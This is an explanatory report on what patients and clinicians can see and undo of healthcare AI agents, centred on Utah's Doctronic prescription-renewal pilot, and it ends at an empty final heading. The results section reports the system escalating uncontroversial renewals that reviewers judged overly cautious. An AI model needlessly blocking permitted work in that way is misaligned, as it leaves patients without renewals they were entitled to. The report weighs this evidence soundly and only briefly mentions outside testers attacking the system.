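# AI agents in healthcare: what patients and clinicians can see of their actions, and what they can undo

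## What healthcare agents are, and what it means to see and undo what they do

An AI agent in healthcare is software that pursues a goal over several steps by operating other software or speaking to people. For example, an agent that answers a clinic's phone may ask why the patient is calling, search the clinic's calendar, book a slot, text a confirmation and add a line to the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps patients' notes, results, orders and messages. Many current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which lets them handle everyday speech and messy documents. Companies sell agents for booking, billing, follow-up calls, triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where) and prior authorization (the approval an insurer must give before a treatment if it is to pay for it).

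Older medical software mostly gives advice, which is called decision support. A program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, for example, puts a number or an alert on a screen, and nothing happens to the patient until a nurse or doctor responds. An agent can act without waiting for that response. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) describe a network of agents that "acts, not merely informs".

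Ordinary automation also acts, but by fixed rules. For example, a system that texts patients two days before every appointment needs only a date and a phone number. *Agentic AI in Dermatology* distinguishes rule-based automation, which applies fixed logic to structured inputs, from agents, which work through unstructured information and can handle situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

Researchers sometimes use the word "agent" more broadly. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies and counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four features: steps that depend on earlier steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory, or several modules with separate roles. A program that searches a patient database in several passes and gives the doctor a summary would qualify, although nothing has changed for the patient at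 that point. The narrower sense, in which an agent changes a booking, an order, a record or what somebody tells the patient, is therefore more useful for examining what people can see and undo.

### Who acts, and when a person checks

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent writes a draft and a person acts on it. Ambient documentation usually works this way. Software records the conversation between doctor and patient and writes a structured note, which the doctor corrects and signs. A system that only drafts is a borderline case under the definition of an agent, although vendors often sell it as one.

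Elsewhere the agent prepares changes and a person approves each one before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. A professor of biomedical engineering interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician reviews the new settings before they go live.

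An agent can also act before anyone checks its decision. In Portugal, the triage system UpHill has sorted more than 40,000 patients who called the national health hotline, and nurses review its decisions to catch errors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR*, a report from a Royal College of Radiologists conference. The report does not give the delay between the call and the review. That delay matters a great deal to the patient, because a nurse who looks within a minute may catch the caller still at home, while one who looks the next morning is doing retrospective review, which means checking decisions after they have taken effect. A human on the loop falls between approval and retrospective review, monitoring the system while it runs and stepping in if needed, though critics doubt that people can do this well for long.

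Approval protects a patient only if the approver actually checks what the agent proposes. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias, and researchers have run experiments on clinicians reading AI drafts to see how many errors they miss. Checking also takes time. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, who expected to save time on routine tasks but to use some of it verifying what the system had done. Most of them were describing expectations, not experience. Still, a hospital that buys an agent to save staff time has an obvious reason to shift gradually from approving actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and the product's name or brochure may not reflect that change.

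### The dispute over autonomy

People in the field do not agree on what "agentic" means. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States between August and December 2025. Developers meant planning, breaking a problem into subtasks, memory and the use of tools. Clinicians and the people who install systems in hospitals meant something closer to automating a workflow with concrete steps. One participant would not call most products agentic because they do only one task. A professor of medicine called the term a buzzword and said the industry uses each year's new label to promise what the previous year's technology could not do.

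The study concludes that fully autonomous AI systems do not exist in clinical settings. One participant rated current systems "0% autonomous", with a physician always in the loop.

Rowland Illing, chief medical officer at Amazon Web Services, told the radiologists' conference that agentic AI is "already running at national scale". He cited as evidence UpHill and BeeHealthy, a platform that several Finnish counties have adopted. According to AuntMinnieEurope, BeeHealthy handles scheduling, identification and consent without a human at any step.

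Much of this disagreement is about what "autonomy" means. The interviewees were mostly thinking of diagnosis and treatment, and by autonomy they meant clinical judgement made without a clinician. Illing counts a process as autonomous when its steps run without a person. Ranisch and Salloch adopt a similar definition, under which a system is autonomous if it works with little or no human intervention after deployment. A booking that no employee handles clearly meets this definition, but most of the interviewees would not have thought of it as a counterexample.

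The interviewees and Illing still disagree. The interviewees also said that autonomy stays tightly constrained in administrative work, which does not fit BeeHealthy as described. Triage is also a clinical judgement, regardless of who reviews it afterwards. Neither side's evidence is strong. All 20 interviewees worked in the United States, the researchers found some of them by referral, and most were researchers or executives rather than practising clinicians. Illing's employer sells the cloud computing on which such systems run, and the conference report gives no error rate for either of his examples. The Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews prescriptions, is harder to reconcile with the interviewees' conclusion than anything Illing mentioned. That conclusion seems about right for diagnosis and treatment in American hospitals in late 2025, but too broad beyond that.

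Definitions also differ on whether an agent must be supervised. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, included a system in their evidence map only if its steps changed the state of a clinical workflow or resource under human-in-the-loop oversight. Ardic (2026) treats oversight as a safeguard that a clinic adds, not as a property of the agent. Ardic's version is easier to work with, because otherwise a program would stop being an agent if the hospital no longer had a nurse checking it.

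Several groups have tried to classify agents' autonomy with numbered scales. One speaker at the radiologists' conference presented five levels, from a system that only observes to one that operates fully on its own, while the market-research firm Black Book uses six. A single level for a whole product probably leaves out too much. The same product may book appointments on its own but only draft replies to medical questions, so each action needs its own level.

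### How many hospitals use agents

The best national figures come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The study used survey responses from 2,203 nonfederal acute care hospitals, collected from April to October 2025 with a response rate of 55% and weighted to represent the country. Of these hospitals, 73% used AI to document visits, 53% to help with scheduling, 53% to simplify or automate billing, 42% to write patient portal messages, 32% to run a patient-facing chatbot and 30% to generate prior authorizations.

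These figures cover AI in general and don't separate out agents. The latest questionnaire from the American Hospital Association (2026), which runs the survey, gives predicting missed appointments as an example of scheduling AI, so a hospital that forecasts no-shows would tick the same box as one whose agent books patients by telephone. The 2026 form adds a separate line for agentic AI that can "complete tasks autonomously", with a scheduling agent as the example. The answers should give a national count of hospitals using agents, which the 2025 data cannot. The form's list of uses has no line for triage or outreach calls.

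Most surveys that ask about agents come from companies with a stake in the answer. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare’s agentic AI readiness* reports the company's research with The Health Management Academy. TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* covers a survey by the consultancy Bain & Company and the investor Bessemer Venture Partners. The access-management vendor Imprivata commissioned the survey covered in TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval*. Other sources include Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) and interviews by the research firm KLAS, which HIT Consultant summarised.

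| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| KLAS, in HIT Consultant | Healthcare organisations, 2025 | One organisation using agentic AI |
| Microsoft | Senior executives of US care providers, published January 2026 | 3% with agents in live workflows, 43% piloting or testing |
| Imprivata, in TechTarget | 250 US healthcare leaders, 2026 | 28% deployed, 44% piloting |
| Bain and Bessemer, in TechTarget | 226 executives of providers, insurers and drug companies, 2026 | Providers: 67% in billing and payment, 49% in the front office, 4% in clinical work |
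| Black Book Research | 182 US operators, November 2026 | 52.7% with at least one live agentic workflow |

Growth in adoption may explain some of the spread, since the lowest figures are the oldest. But Bain and Bessemer counted "semi- or fully autonomous" agents, Microsoft counted live workflows, and Black Book warns that its panel does not yield national rates. None of these figures reliably measures the share of American hospitals with agents.

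In the Bain and Bessemer survey, agents were common in financial and administrative work but rare in medical care. The developers and clinicians in the interview study said the same. Insurers in the survey also reported heavy use, with 62% running such agents in their dealings with members.

### Who can see what an agent did

Observability is the extent to which a person can find out that an agent acted, what it did, what data it used and why. It varies from person to person.

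A patient sees only the end of the process, such as a phone call, a text, a letter or a bill. A confirmation message shows her what was booked, but not whether a clerk or a program chose the slot, or whether the choice was based on an out-of-date referral. If the agent fails to pass on a message from her, she sees no sign of the failure.

A clinician sees more, but in scattered places such as the chart, the inbox and the list of orders. One nurse interviewed by Mache and colleagues welcomed the idea of a system that coordinates next steps, but wanted to "know what it has done and where things have been changed". Whether she can find out depends partly on which account the agent uses. An EHR's audit log automatically records who or what opened or changed data, and when, but if the agent works through a staff member's account, the log shows that person's name. In the Imprivata survey, 37% of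 leaders said their organisation gave agents their identities and permissions in an ad hoc or unapproved way.

In principle, the organisation that operates the agent can see the most, because it can keep call recordings, logs and the instructions it gave the system. In the same survey, 86% of leaders were confident that they had, or would soon have, visibility of their agents' activity. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper on AI-generated software in health informatics, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, but the lower figure deserves more weight because it concerns a specific document and deadline. The records may also be split between two companies' systems, with the conversation in one and the resulting change to the chart in the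 other. Richwine and colleagues found that 83% of hospitals with a patient-facing chatbot got it solely from a source other than their EHR developer.

A regulator normally watches none of this as it happens, and depends on reports, complaints and whatever records it can demand.

An agent's reasons are the hardest thing for any observer to see. A log can show that an agent opened a medication list at 10:42 and sent a message at 10:43, but not why it did so. The language model will write an explanation if asked, but it composes the explanation at that point, and it may not match what produced the action. A physician in the American interview study said that clinicians want to see "the chain of reasoning". This is reasonable, but current systems provide it only in part.

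### Undoing an action, and the time there is to do it

Reversibility is how far people can undo an action and its effects, who can do it, how quickly, and how much effort or money it takes. The word covers several remedies. Suppose an agent cancels a patient's scan by mistake. If the slot is still free, a clerk can restore the booking. This is technical undo, which returns the system to its earlier state. If another patient has taken the slot, the clinic can offer a later date, which offsets the mistake but doesn't give back the lost weeks. If the disease has progressed in those weeks, only compensation remains, in the form of further treatment, an apology or money. A vendor who promises that every action is reversible usually means technical undo. That promise may well be true, but it doesn't help a patient whose slot has been taken.

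Time decides which remedy is still available. The correction window is the time between an agent's action and the moment when nobody can any longer prevent its effect on the patient. An error stays harmless only if

time to notice + time to correct < correction window.

This is our own measure for comparing deployments, and it has no clinical standing, but the idea behind it is familiar to doctors. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up allows a change of course, but unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible. The times in the following examples are invented.

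*A mistaken appointment.* An agent books a patient into the wrong clinic for a date two weeks away. The confirmation arrives at once, she reads it that evening and rings the next morning, and a clerk fixes the error in ten minutes, well before the appointment. In a second case, the clinic is right but the date is wrong. Her symptoms call for a visit within two days, and the agent books one six weeks away. She can move the booking at any time in those six weeks, but she has only two days to correct the mistake in time for the care she needs. She is also unlikely to notice it, because the confirmation looks normal.

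If an agent mistakenly orders ten times the intended dose for a hospital patient at noon, and a nurse is due to give the drug at one o'clock, staff have 60 minutes to find and cancel the order. A pharmacist who spots the error at 12:20 and takes five minutes to cancel the order prevents the overdose with 35 minutes to spare. An equally skilled reviewer who reads the day's orders at six in the evening finds the error too late to prevent it. By then the staff can only offset the dose, with monitoring or perhaps an antidote.

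If an agent leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's record, the omission does nothing until someone relies on it, which may happen tomorrow or in three years. That delay leaves time to correct the record, but the error can go unnoticed just as long because nobody has a reason to reread an old note. Meanwhile, other clinicians copy the incomplete allergy list into letters and referrals, which stay wrong even if someone corrects the original. The founder of a healthcare AI company told the same researchers that software writing patients' histories straight into permanent records, with no human oversight, would make terrible mistakes over enough patients.

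The type of supervision affects how long it takes to notice an error. A person who approves each action can catch the error before the action is taken. With a monitor, the delay is seconds or minutes. With retrospective review, it can be as long as the time between reviews, so daily review may be adequate for routine bookings but useless for hospital drug orders.

### The human baseline

Clinics run by people also make errors that patients cannot see. A receptionist mishears a date of birth, a fax lands in the wrong tray, or a doctor copies forward last year's medication list. Usually the cause goes unrecorded, and sometimes the error does too. An agent can be easier to inspect than the clerk it replaces because software can record every call and log every step.

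Agents have two disadvantages. Xu, Ko and Kvedar warn that an error in one step can carry into the steps that depend on it and compound before a person intervenes. An agent also repeats the same mistake. If it has a wrong instruction about which callers count as urgent, it applies that instruction to every caller, whereas a tired receptionist misjudges a few.

So a fair test gives the agent and staff the same task and counts both the errors and the share of them that someone caught in time. Few such tests exist. Of the 29 systems in that evidence map, 20 had no peer-reviewed evaluation, including all six that handle billing questions, scheduling, front-desk calls and authorizations.

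## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

Since December 2025, people in Utah whose prescription has run out of refills have been able to ask an AI agent to renew it. The agent belongs to Doctronic, which runs an online health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. State law allows only licensed professionals to authorise prescriptions, so Utah used a regulatory sandbox, which suspends certain rules for a limited time to let a company test a product under supervision. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

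The terms are public in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which contains the legal waivers, Doctronic's safety plan and the full list of drugs. Although titled a draft, it is the version that the office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. The division promised not to penalise the company for conduct that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as the company keeps to the terms and its system only renews existing prescriptions. The 12-month term began in October, but The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that the first renewals came in December.

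### From the request to the pharmacy

Suppose a patient has run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. She opens a free account, and an outside firm checks her identity to a federal standard, which stops her from getting extra supplies through multiple accounts. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, dose and instructions, and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. If it cannot read the label or match the name, she gets a message that it cannot help and an email address for technical support, but no referral to a doctor.

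Next, the system checks Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a more recent prescription, such as one with a different dose, a physician licensed in Utah takes over the case. Only this step and the identity check use a source other than the patient.

The system then questions her in eight parts:

1. which drug she takes, at what dose, how often and by what route
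2. what condition it is for
3. whether it is working
4. whether she has noticed side effects
5. what other medicines and supplements she takes, to look for interactions
6. what has changed in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests that her treatment calls for
7. whether she has any allergies
8. whether she has symptoms linked to the drug or the condition

The AI then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It must escalate if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient's answers suggest a complication from the drug. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not specify them. A second language model reviews every conversation for errors.

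An approved renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days. The system is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. A patient can renew only a limited number of times before having to see a clinician in person or by video. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### The list of drugs

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations in nine classes. Some, such as vitamin E, melatonin and antihistamines, carry little risk for most people. The list also includes standard long-term treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them.

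Other drugs on the list can do serious harm if the patient's condition has changed. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said that patients' medical situations have often changed when he sees them after six months. A drug that a patient has taken safely for years may therefore be unsafe over the next 90 days.

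The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, since launch the state has removed both flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in a headache remedy, leaving 190 entries.

The memorandum also proposed extra checks for some drugs that stay on the list. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. A "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would need a physician's visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board,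 lists "clarification of process on certain drugs" among the changes to the pilot but does not name the drugs.

### Three phases, and 250 of what

Physician supervision loosens over three phases. In phase one, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase two, the system sends renewals by itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In phase three, physicians review a monthly sample of 5–10%.

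Each group of medications now advances from phase one separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* as of 24 October 2026. Before the state changed the rule, the pilot advanced after 250 prescriptions in total. The agreement sets phase one at the first 250 patients and phase two at the next 1,000. Becker's Hospital Review, however, reported in January 2026 that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The office does not date the rule change, so the January report may have described a plan that the written terms did not yet reflect.

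The change matters most for riskier drugs such as blood thinners. Under the original count, prior review of blood thinners could have ended after 250 patients on statins and blood-pressure pills, before a physician had checked any blood thinner renewals. Now physicians must first review 250 blood thinner renewals. If the groups match the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will check 2,250 prescriptions before all the drugs leave phase one. How much safety 250 cases can demonstrate is a separate statistical question.

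Each successive phase also leaves the reviewer less time to prevent harm. In phase one, a physician can stop a mistaken renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The agreement sets no deadline for review in phase two. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises a review "soon after the prescription is issued". If the patient collects her tablets the same afternoon, a review the next morning cannot prevent the first dose, and somebody has to recall the prescription or telephone her. In phase three, a reviewer working through a monthly sample may open the case after she has finished a 30-day supply, and at least 90% of renewals would not be in the sample.

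### What the patient, the pharmacist and the doctor can see

Before the questions begin, Doctronic must tell the patient that she is talking to generative AI, how it will use and share her data, and how she can complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before continuing, and she can ask for a human physician at any point.

A patient may find it harder to learn whether a physician has checked her renewal. Doctronic writes on its web page for patients, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, that "a human physician does not need to approve each individual renewal". That is true of the later phases, but in phase one a physician approves each renewal.

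The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and that it carries a licensed physician's name. Doctronic must give pharmacists a direct way to reach its physicians, and a pharmacist with doubts can send any renewal to one of them. But the agreement does not give pharmacists access to the patient's answers, so they have to judge from the prescription and what the pharmacy already knows about the patient.

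The agreement does not require anyone to tell the doctor who first prescribed a drug that the system has renewed the prescription or declined to. A doctor who let a prescription run out so that the patient would come in for a check-up might never learn that the patient had renewed it elsewhere. Individual physicians cannot opt out. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told the medical board that the choice belongs to the patient, according to *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), a report by the Utah public radio station KUER.

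The best record of what happened is the system's own log. Doctronic agreed that every decision point would be "logged and available for review", but the agreement does not specify who may review the log. The company's physicians need access to do their work. The state office receives a monthly report with the numbers of accepted and denied requests, the rates at which physicians agreed, and a random sample of excerpts with the patients' identities removed. The office can ask for more, and state law requires it to audit the companies in the sandbox.

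The agreement gives the patient no comparable access. Utah's telehealth law normally requires providers to create and keep medical records and make them available to each patient. Section 16(A)(3) of the agreement exempts Doctronic's system from this requirement without giving a reason. Doctronic may keep records anyway, and the agreement doesn't change privacy law, which may give the patient a right to her data. But if the system refuses her renewal, or approves one that harms her, the pilot's terms give her no way to read the log that would show what it did.

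### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Each renewal is issued under a physician's name and licence. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* present this as a safeguard, saying that an accountable practitioner is behind every order and that the licensing standards for that practitioner are "untouched". But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber, if the physician relied on the system and did not deal directly with the patient. The named physician would therefore not face state discipline for at least some wrong renewals.

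A harmed patient can still sue, because the agreement leaves her ordinary legal remedies in place. But Doctronic's terms of service were an obstacle. The AI office examined them for its May memorandum and found both a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For someone who pays Doctronic only $4 per renewal, the cap would be $200.

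The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. The state's slides for the medical board list changes to the terms that "clarify liability", and the office now tells the public that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI system, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

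### The results so far

The evidence Doctronic gave the state before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which its system and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and on the treatment plan in 99.2%. The company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. It did not test whether the system could tell when a long-term prescription had become unsafe. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, criticised the limited evidence before deployment, as TechRepublic noted in *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, an article on a later pilot.

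Utah published the pilot's first results in May 2026, in a data sheet covering the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew. For the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

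Some accounts give 97% agreement instead of 91%. The two figures measure different things. As Human Progress explains, two physicians looked at the cases, and in 97% of them at least one agreed with the renewal. If 91% is the average across individual reviews, simple arithmetic gives the rest:

| The two physicians' opinions of a recommended renewal | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both agreed with the AI | 85% |
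| One agreed and one did not | 12% |
| Neither agreed | 3% |

On these figures, the two physicians gave the same answer in 88% of cases, which fits the claim in the state's slides that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. Both physicians objected in 3% of cases. If each had objected to 9% of cases at random, both would have objected in less than 1%. The higher overlap suggests real problems in some of those cases, not just differences in taste.

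Boyd told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Doctronic had been overly cautious, often sending doctors uncontroversial decisions, but the results only partly support him. Measured by individual reviews, the system needlessly escalated about nine of every 100 cases, only slightly more than the six or seven in which it recommended renewal but the reviewing physician wanted more information. It looks clearly overcautious only if the second count is limited to cases where both physicians objected, about two in 100.

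The figures are also limited because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* pointed out. The state has begun an independent review. Doctronic's physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement shows that the system drew reasonable conclusions from the patient's answers, but it can't show whether those answers were complete.

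In a status note on the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months after launch, the state said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that disagreements between the AI and its reviewers carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". This is weak evidence about harm, because the agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it becomes aware of but does not require it to follow up with patients. Someone who bleeds after a renewal will go to an emergency department, where the staff may not know that an AI system renewed the drug.

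The same page mentions a report by outside testers who attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that the pilot's safeguards greatly reduce the risk to ordinary users and prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotal reports that people valued the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages.

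### The medical board's call for suspension

The Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. At a meeting in March 2026, several members objected that the company renews prescriptions without seeing the patient. Smith feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", KUER reported. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Without one, they wrote, patients who keep refilling may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

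The state refused the next day. Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who heads the licensing division, replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They also argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision in phase one. KUER noted that the reply did not give the medical reviewers' overall conclusions.

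This reply answers the board's objection only for phase one. The board objected to a machine authorising refills, and the state pointed to physicians who will stop approving refills in advance once the pilot advances. The state could fairly say that it had not yet decided to advance. But evidence gathered while a physician approves each refill cannot show that AI refills are safe without that approval, so the board had reason to ask what evidence would show it.

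The board's argument also has a weakness, because it compared the system with a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, and many refills happen without a reassessment. The state emphasized this in May.

Since then, the board has set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office, and companies' proposals now go to that group before approval.

### Whether a renewal needs the full record

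Doctronic's system uses the label, the Surescripts data and the patient's answers. It does not automatically have access to the notes and test results in the patient's electronic health record at their doctor's office, which critics of the pilot have objected to. This also limits the escalation rules, which cannot escalate a case based on data the system lacks.

For example, suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes, and a recent blood test showed that her kidneys are working much less well, which can make metformin dangerous. If nobody has told her the result, she can answer all the questions honestly without giving the system a reason to escalate. A physician who reviews only her answers would probably approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement in the statistics.

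Responding to the critics in its May memorandum, the AI office accepted that a full record may contain things a patient does not volunteer, such as worsening kidney function, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, a pregnancy, or a hospital letter stopping the drug. Its main defence was that ordinary renewals often happen without that information too. Emergency doctors frequently prescribe without a full record, and telehealth companies have for years renewed drugs for patients they do not otherwise treat. In primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation.

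This comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who measures the system against an ideal doctor, but the office admitted that precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, and that the comparison was "not a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her, whereas Doctronic's system has only a text conversation. The pilot is for long-term illness, where past results matter most.

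The office considered three options:

- **Require the record.** Doctronic could renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider or she agreed to a free video visit with one of its clinicians.
- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would recommend one or the other on the patient's first or second visit, and would record her reason if she declined.
- **Change nothing.**

The office recommended the second option. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. These are the people the pilot might help most. The office also cited an estimate linking failure to take prescribed drugs to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The pilot has not yet been shown to reduce that problem.

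The argument about access is weaker than it looks. Under the first option, a patient without a regular doctor could have had the free video visit instead, and only people who refused both would have lost the service. Having to attend an appointment would still have been a burden for someone who turned to the AI because appointments are hard to get.

The office also argued that a strict requirement would add little safety, because the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a record matters most. But in the same memorandum, it asks for current laboratory results before renewals of certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also says kidney function is relevant to metformin, which is on the list. For these drugs at least, the office's safety proposals support the critics. The slides for the medical board mention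 "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements", so the state appears to have adopted some version of its recommendation.

### The other Utah pilots

Utah has since approved several more healthcare pilots, some with stricter terms. Legion Health's system renews only certain psychiatric drugs. August AI runs a second refill pilot that is broadly similar to Doctronic's, with a physician reviewing each renewal in the first phase.

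Nolla Health's system goes further than renewal because it may diagnose a condition and start treatment. It handles only mild acne in adults and may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must block or escalate cases involving severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding. Expect Fitness, in the same category, offers assessments and physical therapy exercises.

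| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe skin treatments |
| Review before sending | A physician, for the first 250 prescriptions in each drug group | A clinician, for the first 250 requests | Two independent physicians, for every prescription in the first stage |
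| Agreement with reviewers needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then 99% | At least 95%, and no missed hard stops |
| Review after sending | All of the next phase, then 5–10% monthly | The next 1,000, then sampling | Weekly, then at least 10% monthly |

The hard stops in the table are conditions, such as pregnancy, in which the system must not continue by itself. The state also requires a faster response to harm in pilots like Nolla's. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then immediately returns to full physician review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such deadline or automatic return.

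Doctronic's 91% would not meet Legion's threshold, and neither would 97%. But if two physicians agree in only 88% of cases, as the earlier calculation suggests, no system could agree with both 98% of the time. Legion's narrower range of drugs may produce easier cases, or its reviewers may count agreement differently. Without a common definition of agreement, the percentages in the table do not show which pilot is held to the higher standard.

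### Where the Doctronic pilot stands

The Doctronic pilot was still in phase one when the state wrote its status note, about three months after launch. After the May results were released, Fierce Healthcare also reported that the pilot was in phase one and quoted Pavelle as saying "the AI is still doing all the work", with doctors in the loop. As of 24 October, the office's answers to the public gave the rule for advancing but did not mention any group of drugs that had advanced.

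The original term ended around 24 October 2026. Under the signed agreement, Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months, and the office had to decide before the term expired. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which allow up to two extensions, still described any continuation on 24 October as a decision for the office to make. Without an extension, the waivers lapse and the system can no longer authorise renewals, but Doctronic's physicians can still prescribe under the ordinary rules.

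## Cancelling a prescription after it has been sent

Once an AI system such as Doctronic's sends a renewal to a pharmacy, cancelling it depends on the pharmacy's software and staff. American clinics can cancel a prescription with CancelRx, a standard electronic message from the prescriber's system to the pharmacy's. Researchers have measured how often pharmacies dispensed drugs a doctor had already stopped, and how much CancelRx reduced this. People wrote the prescriptions in these studies, so only some of the findings apply to AI agents.

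### The path of a cancellation

Suppose a doctor stops a patient's blood-pressure drug because it makes her dizzy, and marks it as discontinued in the EHR. At UW Health, an academic health system in Wisconsin, this step sends a cancellation unless the prescriber opts out, according to *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*. The message travels over the Surescripts network, which also carries the original prescriptions. *CancelRx case study* explains that the pharmacy's software can then match the message to the active prescription, alert the staff and block further dispensing. If the software finds no match, the staff have to search for the prescription themselves. The pharmacy then replies with an approval or a refusal.

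Whether the doctor sees the pharmacy's reply to a cancellation depends on the EHR. In athenaOne, the prescription's page shows when the cancellation message was sent, whether it arrived and how the pharmacy answered, according to athenahealth's *Cancellation message sent to pharmacy when you stop a medication*. If the electronic message fails, athenaOne sends a fax or puts a task in the prescriber's inbox to call the pharmacy.

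Most cancellations go through. In a three-month pilot at Johns Hopkins in 2018, the pharmacies approved 428 of 463 cancellation requests, refused 21 and did not answer 14. That left about one in 13 for someone at the clinic to follow up.

Without CancelRx, clinics rely on phone calls, faxes or the patient to tell the pharmacy to cancel a prescription. Some prescribers type the instruction to stop a drug into a free-text field of a new prescription. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* examined this practice. With all of these methods, a pharmacist has to find the old prescription and deactivate it by hand.

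### Where it fails

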